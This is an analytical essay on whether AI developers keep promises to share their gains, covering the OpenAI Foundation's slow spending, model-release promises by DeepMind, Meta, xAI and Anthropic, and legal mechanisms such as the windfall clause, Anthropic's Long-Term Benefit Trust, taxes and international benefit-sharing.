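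Very little of this money has reached anyone yet. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, although it held the new stake for only the last two months of the year. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion it has committed. Not For Private Gain notes that American law requires a private foundation to spend about 5 percent of its assets annually. The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but if it did, the Foundation would have to spend almost $10 billion a year, based on a stake worth nearly $200 billion.

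A new charity has good reasons to start slowly, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash. But OpenAI's leaders expect AGI very soon, so by their own forecast the next few years matter most.

Some of the grants would help people everywhere. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, September 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that researchers can widely use, much as the public genome project shared its data. Other grants are local, and OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists 163 recipients of a $50 million fund, all in the United States. OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake, but has not said whether the stake it gives would come out of the Foundation's shares. The fund and the stakes would benefit Americans, who are a small part of the humanity that OpenAI promised to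 benefit.

OpenAI now plans to sell shares to the public. On the day of the restructuring, Altman called a listing "the most likely path" because of how much capital the company would need (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI had filed its first papers in 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In November, Brockman said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Investors have been less eager than OpenAI hoped. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the valuation it was seeking in a private funding round from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

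A listing would let the Foundation sell shares more easily and so spend faster. Selling shares would not by itself weaken the Foundation's control, because the power to appoint directors belongs to a separate class of shares. But a listed company has many more shareholders who want profits, and the Foundation's board can give up its special shares. The Foundation would have to give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change of control.

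## Release promises at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's largest promise depends on profits it may not make for years. Four of its competitors have made smaller promises, usually about a particular AI model and sometimes with a date, so it is easier to check whether they kept them. Google DeepMind promised biologists access to a research tool, Meta and xAI promised open weights, and Anthropic said it hoped to offer a very capable model to the public once it could do so safely.

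The developers made most of these promises when the model already worked, so the promises mainly test whether a company will release something it already has. Meta's 2024 case for open models is a closer test of the commitment problem because it concerned models that did not exist yet.

### AlphaFold before and after Isomorphic Labs

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and finding a single shape by experiment can take years. On 30 November 2020, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced that AlphaFold 2 could predict these shapes with an average error of about the width of an atom. DeepMind wrote in the announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), that it was "exploring how best to provide broader access to the system in a scalable way". This was a weak commitment, and DeepMind gave no date.

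DeepMind then delivered more than it had promised. On 15 July 2021 it published its methods in Nature and put the code online. Fortune (2021) reported that other scientists would still have to train the system themselves, but the release included the trained parameters, at first for non-commercial use only. A week later, DeepMind and a European research institute opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures, including those of nearly all human proteins. By July 2022 the database covered almost every known protein. Fortune quotes DeepMind as saying it had "pledged to share our methods and provide broad, free access", although DeepMind had not said in its 2020 announcement that access would be free.

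Secrecy would not have preserved much of DeepMind's lead. A University of Washington team published a rival system, RoseTTAFold, on the same day as DeepMind's paper, and released its code too. DeepMind also had no drug business to protect until Google's parent company, Alphabet, set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to develop drugs with this kind of AI.

DeepMind and Isomorphic built AlphaFold 3 together. Like AlphaFold 2, it predicts protein structures, but it also predicts how proteins attach to other molecules, including possible drugs, which makes it much more valuable commercially. When Nature published the paper in May 2024, DeepMind withheld the code. Researchers could use a free website, but it limited daily use and didn't offer predictions for most drug-like molecules. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's science work, told Nature that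 the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery.

Within days of publishing the AlphaFold 3 paper, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It met that deadline on 11 November 2024, when it published the code and let academics apply for the parameters, but companies could not use either. Later that month, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a similar model that companies could use freely, so the paper had evidently conveyed much of the know-how.

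Isomorphic has shared much less of its later work. In February 2026 it announced a drug design system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test, but it kept the system for itself and its partners and did not explain in detail how it works. This did not break a promise, because DeepMind's commitments covered only the two earlier systems.

### Meta's open models

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter arguing for open AI models and released the weights of Llama 3.1, then Meta's best model. TIME quotes the letter's claim that open source would ensure "that power isn’t concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Zuckerberg also explained that giving models away did not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to AI models was not its business.

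Meta never promised to open every model. That April, Zuckerberg had said on a podcast that the company would hold back a model if some change in its abilities made releasing it irresponsible. He repeated the caution more prominently on 30 July 2025 in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, writing that the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should be shared "as broadly as possible", but that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) noted in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* that this suggested Meta might be preparing to open less. Meta's next leading model, Muse Spark, was proprietary.

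Meta partly reversed course a year later. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models small enough for a laptop, and said it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Muse Spark 1.2 was then the most advanced model Meta had on the market, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026).

The weights came out on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free, so others presumably have to pay. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was the promised model.

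By the time Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, it was no longer the company's best model. Three days earlier, Meta had introduced two models that its *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable". Customers can use them through Meta's paid services but cannot download them. Meta therefore kept its promise about Muse Spark 1.2, but the model it released came from its second-best family, although it had promised its best model.

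Meta has also promised to share AI in ways other than releasing weights. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg says Meta will offer free versions of its AI "accessible to billions of people" and sell extra computing power through an auction meant to keep prices low. Most people would get more from a free assistant than from Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and needs two top-end desktop computers to run at home. But Meta decides how good the free version is, and could limit or withdraw it.

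### xAI's older Grok models

In February 2025 Elon Musk said that his AI company, xAI, would generally open the previous version of its Grok model once the next one was fully out.

| Model | What Musk said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | Out "this week" (11 March 2024) | Released on 17 March 2024 |
| Grok 2 | Out when Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months (February 2025); then "next week" (early August 2025) | Released on 23 August 2025 |
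| Grok 3 | Out in about six months (23 August 2025) | Apparently still unreleased in August 2026 |

Musk promised to release Grok 1 less than two weeks after suing OpenAI, partly for keeping its technology closed, so breaking the promise would have been embarrassing. Grok 1's licence allowed almost any use. xAI released Grok 2 about six months after Musk first promised it, and barred people from using it to train other AI models. By then xAI had launched Grok 4, so Grok 3 was nearly due too under Musk's rule of releasing each model once its successor was fully out.

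Indirect evidence suggests that xAI had still not opened Grok 3 in August 2026, more than five months after the date it had given. Musk has said that Grok 3 has about 3 trillion parameters. That August, Axios described the models Meta was opening as the largest American open-source models, and the bigger of those has 816 billion parameters. Grok 3 would have been larger, so if Axios was right, xAI had not yet opened it.

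A model released a year or more late loses most of its value to users. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. When xAI released Grok 2's weights, a year after launching the model, several Chinese developers had already given away stronger models. Researchers can still study an old model, but xAI gave up very little by releasing it. Mozilla's chart of leading models has a separate category for "weights promised, not shipped".

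### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic has never promised open weights. Its most important statement about access concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 but did not make generally available. In a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic said the reason was the model's "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in critical software.

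Anthropic instead gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. After that, users would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also promised to share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

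Anthropic gave everyone else a statement of intent. As Willison quotes it, the company did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but its "eventual goal" was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". It first needed better safeguards to detect and block dangerous outputs, and it planned to try these on a less risky model. Anthropic set no date and would decide for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

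About two months later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not disclose either model's size, design or training data.

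The public release came close to what Anthropic had described in April, including the safeguards, so it is fair to say the company kept its word. It had promised very little, though, since releasing Fable 5 two years later would also have been consistent with an "eventual goal".

### How the promises turned out

| Developer | Promise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Broader access to AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Kept |
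| DeepMind | AlphaFold 3 for academics within six months (2024) | Kept |
| Meta | Open models as a general policy (2024) | Narrowed |
| Meta | Weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (2026) | Kept |
| xAI | Grok-1 within the week (2024) | Kept |
| xAI | Grok 2 within a few months (2025) | Kept late |
| xAI | Grok 3 in about six months (2025) | Apparently overdue |
| Anthropic | Mythos-class models for general users, with safeguards (2026) | Kept |

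The developers were better at keeping promises about a single named model than at keeping general policies. A named model loses value every month, so the promise becomes easier to keep with time, as it did with the fission papers, whereas a policy of openness applies to each new model when it is most valuable. Companies also tend to announce a release when it is nearly ready, so a promise to deliver within weeks is fairly safe.

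The promises that were kept led to very different amounts of sharing. With AlphaFold 2, biologists got the method, the working system and a free database of its results, where they could look up a protein without a powerful computer or any knowledge of AI. Muse Spark Open gives developers a model that Meta cannot take back, but they learn less about how to build one. Of 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined, none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Fable 5 is available to far more people than Mythos Preview was, but they have to pay and Anthropic can cut them off.

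### Safety or commercial advantage?

The two main reasons companies give for holding back a model are that releasing it could be dangerous and that it could help competitors. They usually prefer to talk about the danger, but Kohli was unusually frank about Isomorphic's interests.

AI researchers once routinely put their software online with their papers, according to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis based on 42 interviews. OpenAI departed from this practice when it released GPT-2 in stages, starting with weaker versions, and then offered GPT-3 only through its own platform. A platform lets a developer watch for misuse, block users and charge for access.

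Safety is a convincing reason to restrict access to Mythos Preview. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, but defenders need time to write fixes and get people to install them. A few months of restricted access gives them that time. Releasing the weights would give attackers the model immediately, and users could retrain it to remove its safeguards. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, still thought the risks were credible and the delay "a reasonable trade-off".

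Most of the evidence for a commercial explanation comes from Meta. In 2024, Zuckerberg said that Meta could afford openness because it did not sell access to its models. It now sells access to Muse Wonder and keeps the weights private. Meta evidently considers Muse Wonder safe enough to sell, although selling access allows more control than releasing the weights. Commercial motives can also favour openness. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to open weights partly to regain momentum after its models fell behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

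Outsiders find it hard to tell which reason matters more because both lead to the same decision. An example with invented numbers shows how little they can learn from it. Suppose an outsider thinks that a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. The developer would withhold the weights of a dangerous model 95 percent of the time, and those of a harmless but profitable one 90 percent of the time. Once the developer has withheld them, the outsider should put the chance that the model is dangerous at

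0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 percent.

Refusing to sell access is more informative because it costs the developer revenue. If a developer would refuse for 60 percent of dangerous models but only 10 percent of harmless ones, the chance becomes

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86 percent.

By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview is better evidence of concern about safety than any company's decision to keep its weights closed. The evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone, and calling a model "too dangerous to release" is good publicity. Fortune (2026) points out that Fable 5 came out just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing. That timing looks commercial, but Anthropic had also said it would go ahead with a release once the safeguards were ready.

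Publishing more about the model is of limited help because most readers cannot repeat the company's tests. Anthropic issued a 244-page report on Mythos Preview, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published such a report without selling the model. Anthropic's partners could repeat the tests in the report, but they were also its customers and were gaining an advantage over companies without access.

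It may be more useful to ask whether a restriction matches the danger the company describes. Fable 5's safeguards cover hacking and sensitive biology, the abilities people worried about. The AlphaFold 3 website left out most drug-like molecules, which protected Isomorphic's business more obviously than it protected the public. Outsiders can make this comparison without seeing inside the model, although a company with both safety and commercial motives could still pass the test.

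### Sharing results but not the model

Developers can also publish what a model has produced without releasing the model. In 2020, DeepMind published the predicted shapes of several coronavirus proteins before anyone else could use its system. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published mathematical proofs that their unreleased models had found.

Anyone can check a published proof, use it and build on it. But readers do not learn how to build the model behind it, cannot use the model themselves, and get no share of the profits or say in how the developer uses it. Publishing proofs would therefore meet a promise only to share discoveries, but not a promise to give access to the AI.

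The developer also chooses which questions the model is used to answer. This mattered little for AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind could list nearly all known proteins and publish a prediction for each. Nobody can list all the questions that a general-purpose model could answer, so a hospital or small company depends on the developer taking an interest in its problem. The developer can also publish prestigious results while withholding profitable ones, and outsiders would not know what it had left out.

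The use of Mythos Preview by Anthropic's partners falls somewhere in between. When they use it to fix a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who have never heard of the model.

### Unpublished safety research

Several accounts suggest that AI companies keep a good deal of their safety research to themselves, though it ought to be among the easiest things for them to share. They usually give up little by publishing it, and an accident at one company could hurt the others.

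In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former staff said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival ones. One employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of the safety work there went unpublished. Anthropic researchers have informally described a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurts the company commercially, but they also say that not everything is published.

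These are recollections and anonymous reports, and nobody outside the companies knows how much research they leave unpublished. Much of it probably stays unpublished because writing a paper takes time and many results are minor. Publishing some of it would help attackers. Some methods developed for safety also make a model more capable, so publishing them would help competitors build stronger systems.

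There is better evidence from a similar industry, self-driving cars. Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry for a 2025 study and found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. AI companies could come to see safety knowledge the same way if business customers start choosing models for their reliability.

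Companies can also share this research privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models. This may spread urgent warnings faster than journals would, without informing attackers. But university researchers are not part of the exchange, and the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what the members are required to share.

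## Ways to bind an AI developer to share its gains

When an AI developer breaks a promise to release a model, the usual penalty is embarrassment. A promise to share profits would need stronger protection, because the sums could be enormous when payment came due. Lawyers, economists and the companies themselves have suggested several ways to bind a developer. These can be compared by whether they fix the amount and what triggers payment, who outside the company could enforce them, and whether the developer could change them after it succeeds.

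| Arrangement | Amount and trigger fixed? | Outside enforcer | Could the developer change it after success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract to donate part of very large profits | Yes | Whoever the contract names | Not alone, if the contract is well drafted |
| Trustees who choose company directors | No | Almost nobody | Founders, staff or investors may be able to |
| Charity that owns part of the company | Purpose fixed, payments not | State attorney general | Partly, if regulators accept it |
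| Tax or public shareholding | Yes | Government | No, but a legislature could |
| International agreement | Rarely | Other governments, weakly | Its home government could |

### The windfall clause

Under a windfall clause, an AI firm commits in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) applies the term to profits so large that a firm could earn them only by transforming the economy with AI. It proposes that firms sign before any firm has a serious chance of earning that much.

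They proposed a schedule that works like income tax bands. Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, and the bands grow with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, which gives these figures:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars today | Rate within the band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
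| 0.1–1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a firm that has signed earns $2 trillion in a year. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion, 1 percent of the next $1,080 billion and 20 percent of the last $800 billion:

(0.01 × $1,080 billion) + (0.20 × $800 billion) = $170.8 billion.

That is about 8.5 percent of its profit. A firm earning $130 billion, about what Google's parent company made in 2025, would owe only $100 million.

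Committing early to share a windfall is cheap because the windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, when it would owe $488 billion annually. Discounting those payments at roughly 10 percent a year, they put the expected cost at about $650 million, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. If the chance of a windfall were 20 percent, the cost would be about $13 billion, and higher still if the windfall were closer. A firm therefore has more reason not to sign as its chance of owing money rises.

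O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause would be legal in the United States, where courts give directors wide discretion over charitable gifts and judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and eventually earned him more than $5 billion.

The clause is strong on how much the company must pay and when, since nobody at the company decides when a windfall has arrived. But profit is easier to manipulate than world output, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting. They also leave open who would hand out the money. Seger and colleagues describe a "Distributor" that would find and fund worthwhile projects. If the Distributor signed the contract, it could sue for the money itself. It would not have to prove that a promise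 between other parties was meant to benefit it, as Microsoft had to do against Motorola.

No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's profit cap was the nearest equivalent, and OpenAI removed it. Some executives endorse the general aim of sharing AI's gains. Seger and colleagues quote Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who said it would be "a failure" if a handful of West Coast companies captured most of the value of AI. Anthropic's founders have gone further and pledged to give away 80 percent of their own wealth, but they will choose the causes, and the pledge does not bind the company.

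### Would competing developers join?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out when firms would gain by signing a windfall clause. In the model, firms race to build powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would wipe out everyone's gains. Safety slows a firm down, so firms are tempted to skimp on it.

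Let Δ be the leader's advantage over the second firm, and let e be how bad a firm considers a rival's victory, on a scale where disaster is 1. If the firms know each other's abilities, the leader chooses

safety = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. A firm with a narrow lead and a strong dislike of losing therefore takes large risks.

Under a windfall clause, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Let d be how bad firms consider this donation, again with disaster as 1. Losing to a rival is now less painful, because the rival keeps less, so e falls to

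e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

If Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 without a clause. If the firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, e falls to about 0.28 and safety rises to 0.72. The leader now values a safe victory at 0.9 because it gives some of the prize away, but the pledge still raises its expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.9 × 0.72, or about 0.65.

Bova and colleagues found that in a typical two-firm race, both firms would gain on average by pledging the whole prize if d was at most about 0.4. Firms were more willing to join when the race was more dangerous, such as when it had more competitors.

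These results rest on strong assumptions. One is that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single firm can block it. Two others are that firms cannot earn a windfall without risking disaster and that a disaster hurts them all equally.

Bova and colleagues also concluded that firms would rarely want to leave once they learned who was ahead. Their own model gives some reason for doubt. A leader that is far enough ahead to choose full safety anyway gets nothing from the clause and still has to make the donation. In their typical race, each firm's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and full safety requires a lead of at least 0.5. The chance of such a lead is

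(1 − 0.5/2)² ≈ 56 percent.

In more than half of these races, then, the leader would prefer to have no clause at all.

The model also covers only firms that back out during the race, and assumes that the winner pays afterwards. Bova and colleagues call the risk that the winner won't pay the largest concern, since a firm with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

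### Anthropic's trustees

A company can also give power to people who do not profit from it. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires Anthropic's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

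The law does not specify how much weight directors must give each of these, and courts rarely overrule their judgment. Members of the public cannot sue, and shareholders of a listed company can do so only if they own at least 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Few shareholders with that much stock would object that the company was giving away too little.

Anthropic added a second layer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023. It has up to five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. When the economist Ben Bernanke became a trustee in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no equity in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect most of the board but gives it no claim on profits.

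According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the company's seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, which is enough to elect the other three.

The trustees' power has a limit whose terms are only partly public. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) describe a "kill switch" that existed before the listing and let a supermajority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably dismiss them and the directors they had chosen. Anthropic had not disclosed the required supermajority, although its advisers said it would grow over time. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no such power in the company's charter that October and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement,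 which is not public.

The listing may have changed who can use the override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Either way, people who own shares in Anthropic can overrule trustees who own none.

Stokel-Walker (2026) asks in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when profit and mission collide. For a promise to share, it is equally important who can require the company to share. The trust's purpose does not mention distributing anything, and no rule sets an amount to share or an event that would trigger sharing. The trustees could choose directors who wanted to give away a tenth of Anthropic's profits, or directors who wanted to give away nothing.

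Enforcement is weak as well. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue the trustees, but a trust set up for a purpose has no beneficiaries. Anthropic's advisers say that the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can sue. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let it pursue profit too freely.

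### Do guardians do too little or too much?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments. For example, a bidder might offer a high price for a company and plan to raise its profits by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because one person's shares will not decide whether the bid succeeds. Directors who foresee this adopt the polluting policy themselves to keep the bidder away.

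The founders' 50.1 percent vote protects Anthropic against such a bidder. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the greater danger to AI companies comes from "superstakeholders," indispensable employees and suppliers who own a stake in future profits. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft were both superstakeholders when they forced Altman's return in 2023.

Anthropic has superstakeholders too. By Zinner's figures, Amazon and Google, which supply it with computing power, together owned about 28 percent of its stock after the listing. Their shares carry no general vote, but suppliers also have contracts that govern financing and unpaid rent. Zinner notes that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The company has also committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and any plan to give money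 away will compete with that spending.

Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, and argue that guardians who answer to nobody can hurt both investors and their own cause. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would stop sales by the brand's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the fight that followed, then gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

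They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who dismissed Altman over the mission nearly destroyed the company, and most of them then left the board. They think Anthropic's kill switch makes such a crisis less likely but also weakens the trustees.

Two failures are weak evidence, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Still, their argument suggests a reason to prefer a fixed payment to a guardian's discretion. Investors can estimate the cost of a windfall clause and pay less for their shares, but it is harder for them to estimate the cost of what future trustees might decide humanity needs.

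### What attorneys general can enforce

Charity law offers firmer protection, but it covers only charities. When a nonprofit's directors neglect its purpose, usually only another director or the state attorney general can sue them. If the people a charity is meant to help could sue too, anyone in the world could sue the directors of a charity for all of humanity.

So the public depends heavily on a single official to act on its behalf. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had enough power over OpenAI's restructuring to secure enforceable conditions. Regulators had also protected charitable assets in the 1990s, when Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, became a commercial business and the state made it give about $3 billion to two new health foundations.

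Attorneys general are less suited to supervising a company for decades. Fried and Reiter doubt that they will always have the will, means or political influence to take on OpenAI. Each attorney general also answers to voters in one state, who may not object if a charity meant to benefit humanity spends its money there. Charity law restricts how assets are used more than how quickly they are given away, so the OpenAI Foundation can hold a fortune for years without breaking the law.

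Anthropic has never been a charity, and its trust is legally noncharitable, so attorneys general have no role there comparable to the one they have at OpenAI. OpenAI's investors came to see its nonprofit origin as a burden, but that origin gave the public a protection that Anthropic's design lacks.

### Taxes and public ownership

Governments already claim part of a company's profits through corporate income tax. At the US federal rate of 21 percent, a company with $2 trillion of taxable profit would owe $420 billion, more than twice what it would owe under the windfall clause. Tax authorities can audit the company's books and seize its assets. The company cannot rewrite the law itself, although it can move profits abroad or lobby for changes.

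O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be the better solution overall, but they see two advantages in a windfall clause. It needs the consent of individual firms rather than a political majority, and it can send money across borders. An American tax on an American company goes to the US Treasury, so other countries get only what Congress chooses to give them.

AI companies and their leaders have suggested new taxes and public ownership stakes. In 2021 Altman proposed that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value every year, in shares, into a fund for all American adults. In May 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of a model. That October, Anthropic published a list of ideas for study, including taxes on computing and national funds that own stakes in AI companies. OpenAI later proposed a 5 percent stake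 for the US government.

None of these proposals binds the company that made it, because each leaves the decision to lawmakers, and none appears to have become law. But a rule that applied to every company would remove one obstacle to sharing, because no developer would be at a disadvantage for going first.

A clear advantage of a shareholding over a tax on profits is that a government can benefit from a company that is valuable but has not yet made large profits. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put Anthropic's expected valuation at $1.5 trillion before the listing, so a 5 percent stake would have been worth $75 billion. The drawback is that a government with a stake loses money when it regulates the company strictly.

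Alaska's experience suggests that a public fund's assets are likely to be more secure than its payments. Since 1976 the state's constitution has required it to put part of its oil income into a permanent fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court allowed this because the constitution protects the fund but not the payments. On the verdict scale, this would count as narrowing, because residents lost some of the income but kept the fund.

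### Sharing between countries

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, divide the ways of sharing AI with other countries into three groups. They differ a good deal in how easily a supplier could take the benefit back:

| What countries share | Examples | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Computing power, data, training | Rented computing power, yes; skills, no |
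| Access to AI systems | Apps, paid connections, open models | Hosted services, yes; downloaded models, no |
| Money | Cash, company shares, a development fund | Future payments, yes; shares already transferred, not easily |

They also distinguish three motives for sharing. Some supporters want poorer countries to grow faster, some want those countries to control their own technology, and others want allies, customers, or support for international safety rules. The last motive is probably the most dependable while the interest lasts, because it is the only one that gives a powerful government a selfish reason to share. But a government that shares AI to gain influence can also coerce recipients by threatening to stop.

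Sharing computing power and open models would do the most to help a country develop its own AI, but it could also spread dangerous capabilities or intensify a race between developers. Sharing money carries much less of this risk but leaves the recipient dependent on foreign systems. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk projects, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, while governments negotiate over the rest.

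Those negotiations have produced forums and voluntary funds. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments can discuss benefit sharing there, but the dialogue cannot require it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France and several partners launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects, with $400 million. A year later, at the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries use AI. The fund would equal 0.2 percent of Anthropic's expected valuation, and contributions would be voluntary.

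As of late 2026, no UN or summit agreement appears to require a developer or its home government to share a set amount of its gains from AI. AI has no equivalent of the pandemic flu contracts, which reserve a percentage of future vaccine production for the WHO.

### Could an early promise fix the wrong terms?

The windfall clause depends on firms signing early, when they know least about how AI will make money, so its terms may fail to capture their gains. For example, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. A company earning at that rate would owe nothing under the 2019 schedule, even though investors valued Anthropic at well over $1 trillion. A developer could also use its AI mainly to build up other businesses and report little profit for years. A clause based on market value would require payment in both cases, but it would also require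 payment from companies whose shares might later collapse.

A clause can also set the wrong amount to share. Bova and colleagues found that an early clause may be stronger than safety requires, because a weaker one agreed later would have had the same effect at less cost to the winner. They suggest that letting firms renegotiate might make a clause more credible, which is plausible if someone independent has to agree to the changes. OpenAI's cap had no such safeguard, because one board controlled both sides. A distributor with its own directors and lawyers could agree only to changes that improved its terms.

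Another objection, which OpenAI made to its own profit cap, is that investors will go elsewhere. But a windfall clause costs investors much less than a cap, because it takes at most half of any additional profit. Suppose a company has a 10 percent chance of earning $2 trillion a year and a 90 percent chance of earning $100 billion. Its expected profit is $290 billion, and its expected payment under the clause is about $17 billion, or 6 percent. Investors might reasonably pay about 6 percent less for its shares.

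Even 6 percent matters to investors if a rival offers the same prospects without the clause. Bova and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the clause only once every competitor has signed, but then any one developer can block it by refusing to sign. A law could bind every developer in one country, but not their foreign rivals. Developers could perhaps start with a smaller group, at rates low enough that signatories would not lose their investors to companies that stayed out.
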